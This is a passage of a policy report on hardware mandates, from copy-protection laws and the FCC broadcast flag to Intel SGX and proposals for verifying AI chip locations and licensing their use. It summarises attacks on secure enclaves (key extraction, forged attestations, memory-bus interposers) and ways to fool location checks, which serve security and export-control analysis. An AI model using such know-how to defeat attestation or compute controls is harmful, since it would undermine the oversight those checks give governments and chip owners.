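The bill left the technology open, giving device makers, copyright owners and consumer groups a year to agree on a standard. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, would then have made that standard compulsory, or written one itself if they failed to agree. Either way, manufacturers would have had to comply within about three years of the bill becoming law.

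The standard had to resist attack, allow for repairs and let people record television programmes for personal use at home. Its software had to be based on open source code, which anyone can read and normally change. But the bill would also have made it illegal to knowingly alter the security technology in a device, so owners could have studied the code but not legally changed it on their own machines.

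Hollings argued that film companies would not offer their best work online or on digital television without copy protection, and that without those films, people would not pay for fast internet connections or new televisions. Private talks had gone on for years with little result, and he said industry needed "a nudge", according to InternetNews' *Senate Drops Digital Hammer*. Disney's chief executive, Michael Eisner, welcomed the deadline.

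Technology companies saw the bill as a threat, and College & Research Libraries News named Intel and Microsoft among its opponents. The day after Hollings introduced the bill, the CCIA (2002), a trade association for computer and communications companies, said it would freeze innovation and do nothing to prevent illegal copying. Computer makers had a strong reason to oppose the bill because, unlike the 1992 act, it did not exempt them.

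The bill's prospects were poor from the start. A week before it was introduced, Patrick Leahy, who chaired the committee responsible for copyright law, told a hearing that no such legislation would pass that year. According to the hearing record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Competition, Innovation, and Public Policy in the Digital Age* (2003), he called it "wrong-headed" to leave the choice of technology to a government agency, which might choose a poor one and be no quicker than industry. The bill went to the Commerce Committee, which Hollings chaired, but IT World Canada reported that even there Senator Max Cleland, a fellow Democrat, did not expect any action that session.

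Hollings lost his chairmanship after the Republicans won control of the Senate in November 2002, as the Southeast Missourian's *Music, tech groups reach copyright deal* notes. His successor, John McCain, had said at the February hearing that he was wary of proposals in which the government picked technological winners and losers.

The record companies then broke with the film studios. In January 2003 the RIAA and two technology groups, BSA and CSPP, announced a joint policy in *Recording, Technology Industries Reach Groundbreaking Agreement on Approach to Digital Content Issues*. Computerworld New Zealand's *RIAA, IT groups agree digital rights* reported that they wanted Congress to enforce copyright law but not to require copy protection in devices. Government Technology's *Music Tech Groups OK Copyright Plans* reported that the deal left the Motion Picture Association of America, the studios'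 lobby, politically isolated. The Hollings bill died without a vote.

### The broadcast flag

The studios had more success with the FCC. American stations broadcast digital television without encryption, so anyone with a suitable receiver could record a perfect copy and put it online. The proposed remedy was the broadcast flag, a code in the signal to mark a programme as not for redistribution. The flag would work only if receivers were built to detect it and restrict copying accordingly.

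A private working group produced most of the technical plan, but not all of its members supported the result. TV Technology's *Copy Protection* reports that computer and electronics groups attacked the proposal, and that EFF accused the group of playing down disagreements. The FCC asked for comments in August 2002 and received thousands. Studios and broadcasters warned that without protection the best programmes would move to pay television. Opponents replied that internet connections were still too slow for widespread copying of such large files, and that the flag would cost money and hold back new products.

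In November 2003 the FCC ordered manufacturers to build compliance with the flag into all new devices that could receive digital broadcasts, including suitably equipped computers, from 1 July 2005. It conceded that mass copying was not imminent, but said it had to act in advance. In August 2004 it approved thirteen technologies that manufacturers could use, according to the Federalist Society. A speaker told a later U.S. Senate hearing that manufacturers had begun to develop compliant devices.

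Nine library and consumer organisations challenged the rule in court. To show that it would harm them, they described a university library in North Carolina that put short clips from a Spanish-language talk show online for distance-learning students. The FCC did not dispute that this use was lawful, and the flag would probably have prevented it.

The decisive issue was the FCC's authority. No statute expressly allowed it to control what a television does with a programme after receiving it. The commission relied on its "ancillary" power to make rules that support its other duties. It can use this power only if the subject of the rule falls within its general authority over communication by wire or radio, and the rule reasonably helps it carry out a duty that Congress has given it.

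The FCC argued that televisions met the first condition because the Communications Act of 1934 includes receiving apparatus in its definition of communication. On 6 May 2005 the federal appeals court in Washington disagreed. Judge Harry Edwards wrote, in FindLaw's *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commission*, that the definition covers apparatus only where it is "incidental to" a transmission. The FCC could therefore regulate a television while it was receiving a programme. But the flag did not change how stations sent programmes or televisions received them, and devices had to obey it only after the transmission was complete, when no communication was taking place. Since the rule failed the first condition, the judges did not need to consider the second.

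The judges found support in two older laws that would have been unnecessary if the FCC had already had general power over receivers. A 1962 law let the FCC require televisions to receive all channels, and a 1982 law let it set standards for protecting home electronics from radio interference. The commission admitted that it had never claimed power over receivers after a transmission ended. One commissioner who voted for the rule had said that the issue might be best left to Congress.

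The court did not decide whether the flag was a good idea or whether it conflicted with copyright law. Congress could have revived the rule by giving the FCC the missing authority, and TV Technology's *Appeals Court Strikes Down Broadcast Flag* reports that broadcasters promised to ask for it. Congress never granted it, and the FCC deleted the rule in 2011. The networks kept broadcasting in high definition without the rule. An agency that controls the export of AI chips could face the same question of authority if it also wanted to control how they behave years after delivery, unless Congress settles the question by statute, as the Chip Security Act would.

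### The price of agreement

The first two mandates were possible because industry agreed to them, but getting that agreement limited what they could do. Computer companies tolerated the 1992 act because it exempted computers, and the 1998 rule passed easily partly because it exempted digital devices. People soon did most of their copying with the exempted products. Hollings tried to avoid this by defining the covered products so broadly that almost every technology company had a reason to oppose him.

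The FCC could act without a vote in Congress, but this left its rule without a clear legal basis. Agreement among manufacturers would not have protected the rule either, because the studios and electronics companies had no power to bind the librarians and consumer advocates who got it overturned.

These four cases are a small sample, and all of them concern copyright, where powerful American companies were on both sides. It is hard to tell how much the two successful rules worked because both sides agreed to them and how much because the rules were cheap and narrow.

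Broadcasters eventually found a way to protect their programmes without the FCC's flag. Since 2023, many stations using the newer ATSC 3.0 television standard have encrypted their signals. Manufacturers need security certificates from a body the broadcasters set up to make receivers that can decode these signals, much as DVD player makers needed keys from the studios' licensing association.

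## Intel SGX and its withdrawal from personal computers

Intel began building Software Guard Extensions (SGX) into PC processors in 2015 and left it out of new ones about five years later. SGX creates secure enclaves, protected areas of a processor that the rest of the computer, including its operating system, should not be able to read. A company could use an enclave to run a program on a customer's PC and keep secrets there from the customer. No law obliged Intel to offer SGX, so it was free to stop. Newer PCs can't play 4K Blu-ray discs because they lack SGX. Intel still includes it in server processors. In 2025 academic teams showed that people with physical access to a server could undermine SGX's protection, and Intel replied that the product doesn't promise to protect against such attacks.

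### What an enclave protects

A remote party relying on a TPM has to judge all the software that the computer has started, but with SGX it has to trust only the processor and a few enclaves signed by Intel. The remote party doesn't have to trust Windows, the start-up software or the owner, as van Schaik, Seto and colleagues explain in *SoK*, a survey better known as SGX.Fail.

An enclave holds one program or part of one. The processor takes a fingerprint of the program as it loads, and encrypts the enclave's data before sending it to main memory. The computer's owner can shut the enclave down but should not be able to look inside it.

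SGX was originally meant for copy protection, according to *Technology preview* (moxie0, 2017). (moxie0 is the online handle of Moxie Marlinspike, who founded the messaging app Signal.) A film service could send a film to an enclave on the viewer's PC, knowing that the enclave was running the genuine player and not a program that would save a copy. Signal instead put the enclave on its own server, to protect its users from Signal itself.

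### Signal's contact discovery

When someone installs Signal, the app has to find out which phone numbers in their address book belong to other Signal users. Sending the whole address book to Signal's server would show Signal who knows whom, so at first the app sent fingerprints (hashes) of the numbers instead. This hid very little, because there are only ten billion ten-digit numbers, and a computer can calculate all their fingerprints and look for matches. Signal said that it did not keep the data, but users could not check this, and a hacker or a government might have made the server keep it.

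With SGX, the process went roughly like this:

1. The app opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave, so the rest of the server only passes on messages that it can't read.
2. The enclave identifies itself to another enclave on the same processor, one that Intel wrote. Intel's enclave signs a statement that contains the fingerprint of Signal's program.
3. Intel's attestation service checks the signature and confirms that it comes from a genuine processor with SGX.
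4. The app compares the fingerprint with that of the program Signal has published. Anyone can build the program from its source code and get the same result.
5. If the fingerprints match, the app sends the phone numbers. The enclave looks them up in the list of registered users and sends back an encrypted answer.

If Signal secretly changed the program to record address books, its fingerprint would change too, and the app would refuse to send anything.

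An enclave's memory is encrypted, so the server's operating system can't read its data, but it can see which parts of the memory the enclave uses. Someone who knew where each registered number was stored could watch which parts the enclave read and work out which number it was looking up. Signal's 2017 design therefore went through the entire list of users for every batch of requests, so that the pattern revealed almost nothing.

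This method became too slow as Signal grew. *Technology Deep Dive* (gconnell, 2022) describes a replacement that moves each piece of data to a new random place whenever the enclave uses it. In a simplified example with a billion users, a search takes about 30 steps, and each step reads 30 blocks of memory and writes 30 back. The total is 30 × (30 + 30) = 1,800 operations, compared with a billion under the old method.

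Signal, not Intel, had to do all this extra engineering. In 2017 moxie0 expected the finished design to stay secure against anyone who controlled the server, "even if they were to attach physical hardware to the memory bus", which connects the processor to the memory.

### Intel's control over enclaves

At first Intel decided who could use SGX. A developer could test an enclave freely, but only in a mode that left its contents open to inspection. To run it with full protection, the developer needed a commercial licence, after which Intel added the developer's key to an approved list. Intel's published criteria were that the developer followed secure practices and that the program was not malware, spyware or another nuisance.

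There was a good reason for such a list, because an enclave that hides its contents from the owner also hides them from the owner's antivirus software. But the list also meant that people who wrote enclaves for their own PCs needed Intel's approval to run them properly.

Intel also ran the attestation service, for free. The signatures used a version of direct anonymous attestation, the scheme first published for the TPM. This protected users' privacy, but a company that wanted to check a signature had to ask Intel.

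Large companies disliked depending on Intel for attestation. In December 2018 Intel's *An update on 3rd Party Attestation* said that customers had consistently asked to build their own attestation services, and Intel released software for doing so. On server processors with the necessary feature, the machine's owner could now decide which enclaves to start. Most PC owners never got this control. An Intel support employee told a developer that there were "no plans to widely enable" the feature on PCs, and that the few PCs that had it were for development.

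Intel later dropped the original kind of attestation from its main line of server processors, mostly because data centre customers had already moved to the new kind, which relied less on Intel. It closed the original attestation service on 2 April 2025, saying that many of the products that used it were no longer supported. Most PCs with SGX had no other form of remote attestation, so they probably lost the ability when the service closed.

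A company can now check a server's attestation without contacting Intel each time, but Intel still runs the certification service that other companies' attestation depends on. If Intel's certificates were wrong, every check that relied on them would be wrong too.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 forum post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, suggests that Intel and AMD probably keep the root keys of the processors they sell, and that the US government could secretly order them to hand over keys for particular machines. Combined with a similar order to the cloud company running the machine, this would defeat the protection. The engineer calls the idea speculative and gives no example of it happening.

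### Slow repairs

Researchers soon found ways to bypass SGX. *A Survey of Published Attacks on Intel SGX* (2020) counted more than 20 attacks by June of that year. More have followed, and Cybernetica's *An Overview of Vulnerabilities and Mitigations of Intel SGX and Intel TDX* (2025) also covers TDX, Intel's newer design for servers.

Signal had worked to prevent attacks that infer secrets from an enclave's pattern of activity. Other attacks exploit mistakes in the enclave's own program. Developers can do much to defend against both kinds. But Intel has to repair the flaws that let the processor leak an enclave's data through parts the enclave shares with other programs, or that let an attacker use the power supply to observe or disturb the enclave, because developers can do little about them.

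In August 2018, researchers disclosed Foreshadow, one of the worst attacks on SGX, and showed that it could extract the private keys that processors used for attestation. Anyone with such a key could sign a false statement that a program was safely inside an enclave.

Intel usually repaired flaws with new microcode, the low-level instructions that govern how a processor works. Getting the microcode to users was slow because SGX is designed to protect against a possibly malicious operating system. An update through Windows could fix the flaw but could not restore the machine's trusted status in Intel's attestation service. Only an update included in the start-up firmware could do that, and the computer's manufacturer had to test and publish the firmware for each model. The owner then usually had to install the firmware by hand.

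Van Schaik and colleagues measured the delay by collecting every firmware update they could find from six manufacturers and checking when each manufacturer fixed six well-known SGX flaws. The median repair took 25 days at HP, the fastest, 125 days at Lenovo, the slowest, and 52 days at the typical manufacturer. These figures understate the delay because they exclude products that never got a repair and cover only the time from a flaw's publication until a repair was available, not until users installed it. By contrast, an earlier study of ordinary software found that nearly 79% of security flaws had a fix by the time they became public.

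Intel could also be slow to stop vouching for machines with a known flaw. Researchers told Intel about the ÆPIC Leak flaw in December 2021 and published it in August 2022. Two months later, unpatched machines with the flaw still passed attestation as fully trusted. According to SGX.Fail, the website for the survey *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, Intel allows such delays to give manufacturers time to update their machines. Intel had planned to end this one in March 2023. After van Schaik and colleagues reported their findings, it moved the date to 29 November 2022, though the delay lasted until January for some popular servers and desktops.

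They had found a way into Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its users' transactions private by processing them in enclaves. Every participating machine held the same master key, which could decrypt every private transaction since the network began. The researchers bought a server with the flaw, joined it to the network in the normal way and extracted the key from it. The network's developers reacted within days by cancelling their registration with Intel's attestation service, which stopped new machines from joining. But a new key could protect only future transactions, and nobody can be sure that the researchers were the first to get the old one. The developers estimated that 4% of the machines already in the network might have had the flaw.

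CyberLink's PowerDVD, the only program licensed to play 4K Blu-ray discs on PCs, kept its decryption keys in an SGX enclave. Intel's service flagged machines with a known, unrepaired flaw, but CyberLink chose to have PowerDVD accept them anyway. Van Schaik and colleagues used such a machine to extract the keys for 4K discs.

CyberLink had understandable commercial reasons to accept unpatched machines. Few PCs could play the discs, and many customers would not have known how to update their firmware. Refusing unpatched machines would have lost CyberLink those customers at once, while the harm from accepting them was uncertain and fell mostly on the film studios. Streaming services made a similar decision when they kept sending films to an old Android phone that no longer got security updates. Attestation can show that a machine is unsafe, but the company that receives the result may have good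 commercial reasons to ignore it.

### Why Intel dropped SGX from PCs

The gHacks article *Intel's dropping of SGX prevents Ultra HD Blu-Ray playback on PCs* reported in January 2022 that Intel's datasheets for its 11th- and 12th-generation Core desktop processors listed SGX as deprecated. The 11th generation had been on sale in laptops since 2020 and in desktops since 2021, so many people had bought a PC without SGX before the change attracted much attention.

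Intel vice president Rao briefly explained the withdrawal in *Rising to the Challenge*. He wrote that Intel had moved away from SGX on PCs to focus on "purpose-built security technologies" that suited its partners and the ways people use PCs. SGX would continue in Xeon, Intel's line of server processors, where he said it was "full steam ahead".

Other explanations are inferences. Intel may have dropped SGX from PCs because it needed constant repair. Hackaday's *SGX Deprecation Prevents PC Playback Of 4K Blu-ray Discs* mentioned the many vulnerabilities found since 2015. Intel kept SGX in servers, which had many of the same flaws, but the flaws may have mattered more on PCs because a data centre has staff to install firmware and most households do not. Lack of demand is at least as plausible an explanation. Apart from playing 4K discs, SGX did little that a home user would notice, and What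 Hi-Fi?'s *Intel discontinues support for UHD Blu-ray discs in its newest PC chips* pointed out that few PCs had a disc drive.

Technical difficulty is a less likely reason. Intel's Xeon E-2300 processors for small servers have SGX and are closely related to the 11th-generation desktop chips, so Intel could probably have kept SGX in PCs.

Server customers, unlike PC buyers, wanted enclaves and would pay for them. Echevarria recalls in *From Data Protection to Competitive Edge* that SGX took a fair amount of skill to use when it reached data centres in 2018. Cloud companies such as Microsoft, Alibaba and IBM later offered it to their own customers. Rao's examples include the University of California, San Francisco, which used a service based on SGX to test medical algorithms on other organisations' patient data without exposing the records or the algorithms.

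Intel has since added Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which protects a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside a real one. Customers can move existing software into it with little change, while SGX usually requires them to split a program into protected and unprotected parts. AMD sells a similar design called SEV-SNP. Intel (2026) still lists SGX alongside TDX. According to its release notes, Intel expects to stop updating its SGX software for Windows by the end of 2026. This does not affect the Linux versions, which most servers would use.

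### The end of 4K Blu-ray on new PCs

The licence for 4K Blu-ray discs required hardware protection that only SGX provided on PCs. When Intel removed SGX, new computers could no longer play the discs. Intel confirmed this on a support page in April 2022 and was still giving customers the same answer in September 2024. Ordinary Blu-ray discs still play.

CyberLink said it was "no longer practicable" to support 4K discs on newer processors and versions of Windows. It also warned that future driver updates could remove SGX from older PCs that still had it. A customer who had bought a suitable drive, PowerDVD and 4K discs could therefore become unable to play the discs on her PC after replacing it, and perhaps after just updating it. She could still buy a separate player for her television.

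Nobody seems to have intended this. The studios wanted strong protection for their discs, and Intel wanted a simpler set of features for PCs. But the studios had made a film format depend on a component that Intel could drop without asking them. People who had the keys from PowerDVD could in principle play the discs without SGX.

### The 2025 findings about physical access

In September and October 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on servers with enclaves. In each attack, the researchers placed a device between the processor and the memory. A team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham published Battering RAM, and a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published WireTap. Some of the WireTap researchers then extended their work as TEE.fail. (A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is a general term for an enclave or a protected virtual machine.) The Hacker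 News (2025) reports that the WireTap team extracted an attestation key from a server whose status was fully trusted.

They exploited a weakness in how the processors encrypt memory. Enclaves on early PCs had to share 128 MB of protected memory, which Signal had found too little for its list of users. For large servers, Intel adopted simpler encryption that can cover far more memory but protects less well against someone who can observe the memory directly. This made enclaves useful to cloud companies, which keep strangers away from their machines.

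The findings cover most of the servers that offer this kind of protection. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), the first two findings concerned its third-generation Xeon processors, and the TEE.fail attack extended the work to the fourth and fifth generations and to Xeon 6. SecurityWeek reports that TEE.fail also worked against AMD's SEV-SNP. It could also compromise Nvidia's confidential computing, which protects work on AI chips together with the processor beside them. An attacker could then run AI software without the protection its owner believed was there.

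According to the Ritual engineer's post, the equipment cost about $1,000. In one test, TEE.fail forged a statement full of meaningless fingerprints, and it passed the standard check with the highest level of trust.

Intel thanked the researchers but maintained that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD took the same view, and SC Media reported that neither company planned a fix. The Ritual engineer writes that new microcode could not solve the problem, so affected processors will have the weakness for as long as they are in use.

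The companies' position is reasonable for the customers they have in mind. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that the technology separates the company that runs a chip from the one that secures it and from the customer whose data it processes. A hospital that rents a server from Microsoft wants to be sure a hacker or a curious employee can't read its records. Microsoft wants that too, and has guards and cameras to keep intruders out. An intruder would have to get past them to attach a device to the right server, and would risk leaving evidence. Dionna Glaze, who worked on these protections at Google, thinks their real value is to make it too expensive for anyone to force a cloud company to give up its customers' data (quoted in the Ritual engineer's post).

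Many blockchain networks let anyone with a suitable machine join from anywhere, so they could not rely on guards. The WireTap researchers advised them to require permission as well as a suitable machine. The Ritual engineer found that every network that published a response either already restricted who could run its machines or began to do so afterwards. Secret Network, for example, now admits machines in Microsoft's data centres automatically but requires approval for others. These networks now treat a machine's location and its operator's identity as part of the evidence, because a signature from the processor is no longer enough.

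Intel has since described two relevant measures. In a technical paper revised in April, Intel (2026) describes an optional mode that stores a short check value with each piece of memory so that the processor can detect altered data. This helps against an attacker who tampers with the memory, but does not by itself stop one who only observes it, as in WireTap and TEE.fail. Intel has also published a design for an ownership endorsement, a signed statement from the company operating a server that the machine is under its control. The tools for using it were not yet available when the Ritual engineer wrote.

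### When the owner is the attacker

These answers work much less well when the machine is meant to restrain its own owner. A data centre's guards work for the owner, so they will stop a burglar from opening a server but not the owner's engineers, who can take as long as they need and have no reason to report what they find. A physical attack is an unlikely crime by an outsider for a hospital that rents a server, but it is one of the first things to expect when an exporter wants a chip to report on a hostile buyer.

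SGX was used early on for this harder problem, in copy protection meant to stop PC owners from copying films. Intel has mostly left that market. The remaining server products are for customers who distrust a cloud company's software but trust its physical security, so Intel's exclusion of physical attacks suits these customers. Anyone who wanted to use the same hardware against its owner would need protection from physical attacks, which Intel and AMD do not offer.

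An attestation also gives little evidence of where a machine is. The Ritual engineer notes that Google publishes the start-up software for its protected virtual machines, and that anyone can run it on a suitable server at home. The resulting attestation looks the same as one from a Google data centre, because nothing in it comes from Google. An ownership endorsement would fix this for customers who trust Google to sign honestly. It would be of little use to an exporter who suspects a data centre's operator, because that operator would sign the endorsement.

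## What AI chips already enforce and what has been proposed

In 2021 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, began selling graphics cards designed to slow down when their owners used them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Miners overcame the limit in just over a year. Nvidia's data-centre chips have stronger protection, but so far it mostly serves the companies that own or rent them. Researchers have proposed using or extending this protection so that a chip could show roughly where it is, stop working when its licence runs out, or follow rules that several governments have agreed on.

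### The mining limiter

Cryptocurrency mining earns new coins through vast numbers of repetitive calculations. Ethereum miners ran these on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that draw the images in computer games and that Nvidia later adapted for AI. During the graphics card shortage of 2020 and 2021, miners used automated purchasing programs to buy up gaming cards, according to TechPowerUp. Nvidia wanted more of these cards to reach gamers, and it also had a separate line of cards to sell to miners.

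Chip makers often have commercial reasons to control how customers use a product. O'Gara and colleagues mention companies that bought Nvidia's gaming cards in bulk for AI training, in breach of its terms of service.

The first card with the limiter, the RTX 3060, went on sale in February 2021. It ran games normally but mined Ethereum at about half its unrestricted speed. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*, Nvidia did this by changing the hardware, the start-up firmware and the driver (the program through which Windows controls the card).

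Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally lifted the limit. In March it gave software developers and Windows testers a driver that lacked part of the limiter, as AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* reported. Nvidia said it had "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew the driver, but by then other websites had copies. The driver was genuine and the cards accepted it, so miners did not have to break any protection.

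Nvidia kept the limiter and extended it to new versions of its other gaming cards. In February 2022 a hacking group called Lapsus$ broke into the company's network and stole source code and employees' passwords. The group threatened to publish the material unless Nvidia removed the limiter from its cards. Nvidia refused, and the group published part of the stolen material. The leak included two expired certificates for signing Windows software, which criminals soon used to make malware look like Nvidia's software.

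Mining programs had meanwhile recovered some of the lost speed, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash announced that its software restored all of it. A new Nvidia driver brought the limit back later that month, according to The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Restores Cryptocurrency Mining Limiter in GeForce RTX 30 Series*, but miners had no reason to install it.

Ethereum ended mining in September 2022, when it changed how it verifies transactions. Nvidia removed the limiter from its drivers the next month (KitGuru, *Nvidia removes Lite Hash Rate limiter with its latest graphics driver*). Digital Trends wondered whether the company thought mining no longer mattered or wanted to clear its stock of older cards. TechPowerUp judged that the limiter had failed to ease the shortage. It may still have deterred some miners for a while, but the effect is hard to measure because coin prices were changing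 at the same time.

### What a data-centre GPU contains

Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU introduced in 2022, has a separate security component that carries out secure boot. Nvidia also lists rollback protection in a product description quoted by Petrie (2024) in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*. Rollback protection stops owners from going back to older firmware. The chip stores the lowest version number it will accept, and that number can only rise.

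With rollback protection, Nvidia could fix a faulty release and then raise the minimum version number so that the faulty version no longer runs, provided the owner installs the fix. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges that the H100's rollback protection is probably not secure enough and that enforcement could require new chips.

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs also offer confidential computing, which extends the protected virtual machines of server processors to the GPU. A company that rents a GPU can use this feature to hide its data and AI model from the cloud company that owns the machine. Each GPU also has its own private key for remote attestation. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), Petrie says that, according to Nvidia's documents, this key is on the chip itself, where it is very small and difficult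 to remove. However, the TEE.fail attack of 2025, which required physical access to the server, could defeat this protection too.

Nvidia uses the same technology in software for monitoring large numbers of GPUs. It announced the software in December 2025 as an optional service that customers would install themselves, and made it generally available for free in May 2026 under the name Fleet Intelligence. The software sends data on temperature, power use, errors and configuration to Nvidia's cloud, where customers can view it. The software can't change a GPU's settings, and its source code is public, so customers can see what it sends.

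Once a day, or whenever the customer asks, the service also uses remote attestation to check that each GPU is genuine and unaltered. According to Nvidia, one of its servers returns a pass or a fail. Nvidia therefore vouches for the keys, decides which configurations are acceptable and judges each GPU's response. This check works only on Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The H200s that Nvidia may sell to China can report their temperature to Fleet Intelligence but cannot prove their identity this way.

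Less than a year after the announcement, the service became mandatory for some customers. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cited a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to join the service to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require the service for "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States. These companies can use the service to show the identity and location of their chips in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls.

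Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 GPUs at the time of the announcement. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) points out that Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start, which chips it covers, or what would happen to a company that refused.

No law obliges neoclouds to accept Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool, but they need Nvidia's chips. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) spoke to a sales executive at an American server company with customers in Malaysia. The executive worried that new export rules were slowing business with honest customers, but said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped get orders approved.

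The service can report on a chip but cannot stop it from running. The main proposals would either make such reports harder to fake or let someone restrict the chip.

| Proposal | What it checks or limits | New hardware | Who holds the keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification by reply delay | Whether a chip is near a trusted server | None in recent chips, but a network of servers | The chip maker, and whoever runs the servers |
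| Licences that expire | Whether a chip may run at all | Perhaps none for a first version | A regulator for the licences, the chip maker for the firmware |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Many kinds of rules about how a chip is used | A second processor and a tamper-proof enclosure | Anyone from the owner to a group of states |

### Location verification by reply delay

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes a way to check a chip's location by timing its replies. A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip an unpredictable number. The chip signs the number and returns it, and the landmark measures how long this took. Because no signal travels faster than light, the measured time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the landmark.

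A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, the figure used in *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*. It has to travel both ways, so if the reply arrives after *t* milliseconds:

greatest possible distance = 200 km × *t* / 2 = 100 km × *t*

A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within about 1,000 km of the landmark. If the landmark is in Singapore, a chip that replies that quickly cannot be on the Chinese island of Hainan, which is almost 2,000 km away, or on the Chinese mainland, which is farther still. A reply from either would take about 20 milliseconds or more.

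The true distance is usually much shorter than this limit, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delay. Each millisecond the chip spends signing also adds 100 km to the limit. A very cautious inspector might allow for radio or laser links through the air, which carry signals at about 300 km per millisecond. Ten milliseconds would then give a limit of 1,500 km, which still rules out Hainan.

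A slow reply proves much less, because a chip that answers after 60 milliseconds could be in Shenzhen or in Singapore with a poor connection. The check can therefore clear a chip of suspicion but cannot show that someone has smuggled it. Owners could delay replies on purpose, but AI Frontiers notes that this would make the range of possible locations suspiciously wide, which might prompt an investigation.

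With several landmarks, the chip must be where all their circles overlap. But near some borders, the physical limit is too loose to show which side the chip is on. Taiwan is about 130 km from mainland China at the nearest point, so a landmark in Taiwan could rule out the mainland only if the reply took little more than a millisecond.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an unsigned design document that builds on Brass and Aarne's report and shares its title, proposes a tighter limit. The landmarks send signals to one another over known distances to measure how far ordinary internet traffic travels in a given time. The design then sets the limit so that about 95% of these measurements fall within it. This narrows the chip's possible location to a much smaller area, but the result is a statistical estimate, so a chip that is where it is supposed to be will sometimes appear to be elsewhere.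 The document recommends using the fastest of about 20 measurements and flagging a chip only if suspicious readings persist over hours or days.

The tighter limit is also easier to cheat. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that someone with fast private lines could make a chip appear to be in a different place. Even private lines cannot beat the physical limit. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that an adversary might take over some of the landmarks. They suggest placing many landmarks near high-risk countries and keeping a register of where each chip should be.

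The answer must also come from the right chip. Most GPUs can't run the check alone, so an ordinary processor in the same server handles the messages and passes them to the GPU to sign. According to the design document, this processor must not be able to copy the GPU's key or use it remotely. If it could, the delay would show the processor's location rather than the GPU's.

### Tests and blind spots

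According to the design document, earlier studies used 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States to locate ordinary computers to within about 100 km. That is easily accurate enough to tell Singapore from China. Voltgrid News reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, so the method cannot reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres.

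Fewer tests have involved AI chips. Avellar and Grunewald mention a rudimentary prototype for the H100. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a test that compared reply times from a GPU in a cloud data centre with the centre's true location and 11 false ones around the world. The times fitted the true location and ruled out all but two of the false ones.

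Of the 169 landmarks that responded, one reported a reply in under a millisecond, which was impossible from its registered location. The researchers discarded it because that location was evidently wrong. The method therefore needs landmarks whose locations are reliably known.

Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had also built software that could indicate which country a chip was in, and that it had demonstrated the software privately, according to The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). The software relies on reply delays, and Avellar and Grunewald write that the landmarks would be Nvidia's own servers. A government that used the results would then depend on Nvidia for both the chips' keys and the measurements.

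Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle for a company of Nvidia's size. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. They consider the method feasible within about a year. In 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also rated its feasibility as high, but estimated that it would take two to four years.

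A larger problem is that smuggled chips may never be checked. The location check works only when a chip is switched on and connected, so it can't detect diversion from a ship or a warehouse. It also can't show who is using a chip. A company in China might rent time on a GPU in Malaysia, and the GPU would pass every check.

Avellar and Grunewald therefore want to combine the check with others, such as visits to data centres, though visits can fail too. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle servers to China. The men allegedly showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial numbers in place of servers that were already gone. A signed reply from a working chip would have been much harder to fake than the serial numbers.

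Inspectors could also choose serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. If a company had diverted a tenth of its chips, a request for 20 would have an 88% chance of including at least one missing chip. Avellar and Grunewald do not expect sending in chips to be a great burden, because data centres regularly remove faulty GPUs. Embassies would have extra work, since they would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake.

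### Licences that expire

A location check does not stop a smuggled chip from working. Petrie's proposal, which builds on two reports from January 2024, would do so by requiring each chip to have a series of licences, small files that a regulator signs. Each licence has its own number, names one chip, and allows a certain number of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace the chip's work. Petrie's example allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which would last just under seven days at 1.7 billion cycles per second, roughly the speed of an H100.

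The chip would use its licences as follows:

1. When it starts, it checks the signature on its firmware and then looks for a licence in its memory.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that its number is higher than that of any licence used before, and that the regulator's signature is valid.
3. If it has no valid licence, it refuses to compute and asks for one. Otherwise it permanently records the licence's number, so that nobody can use the licence again, and starts work.
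4. It counts down the allowed cycles. When none are left, it stops and looks for another licence.

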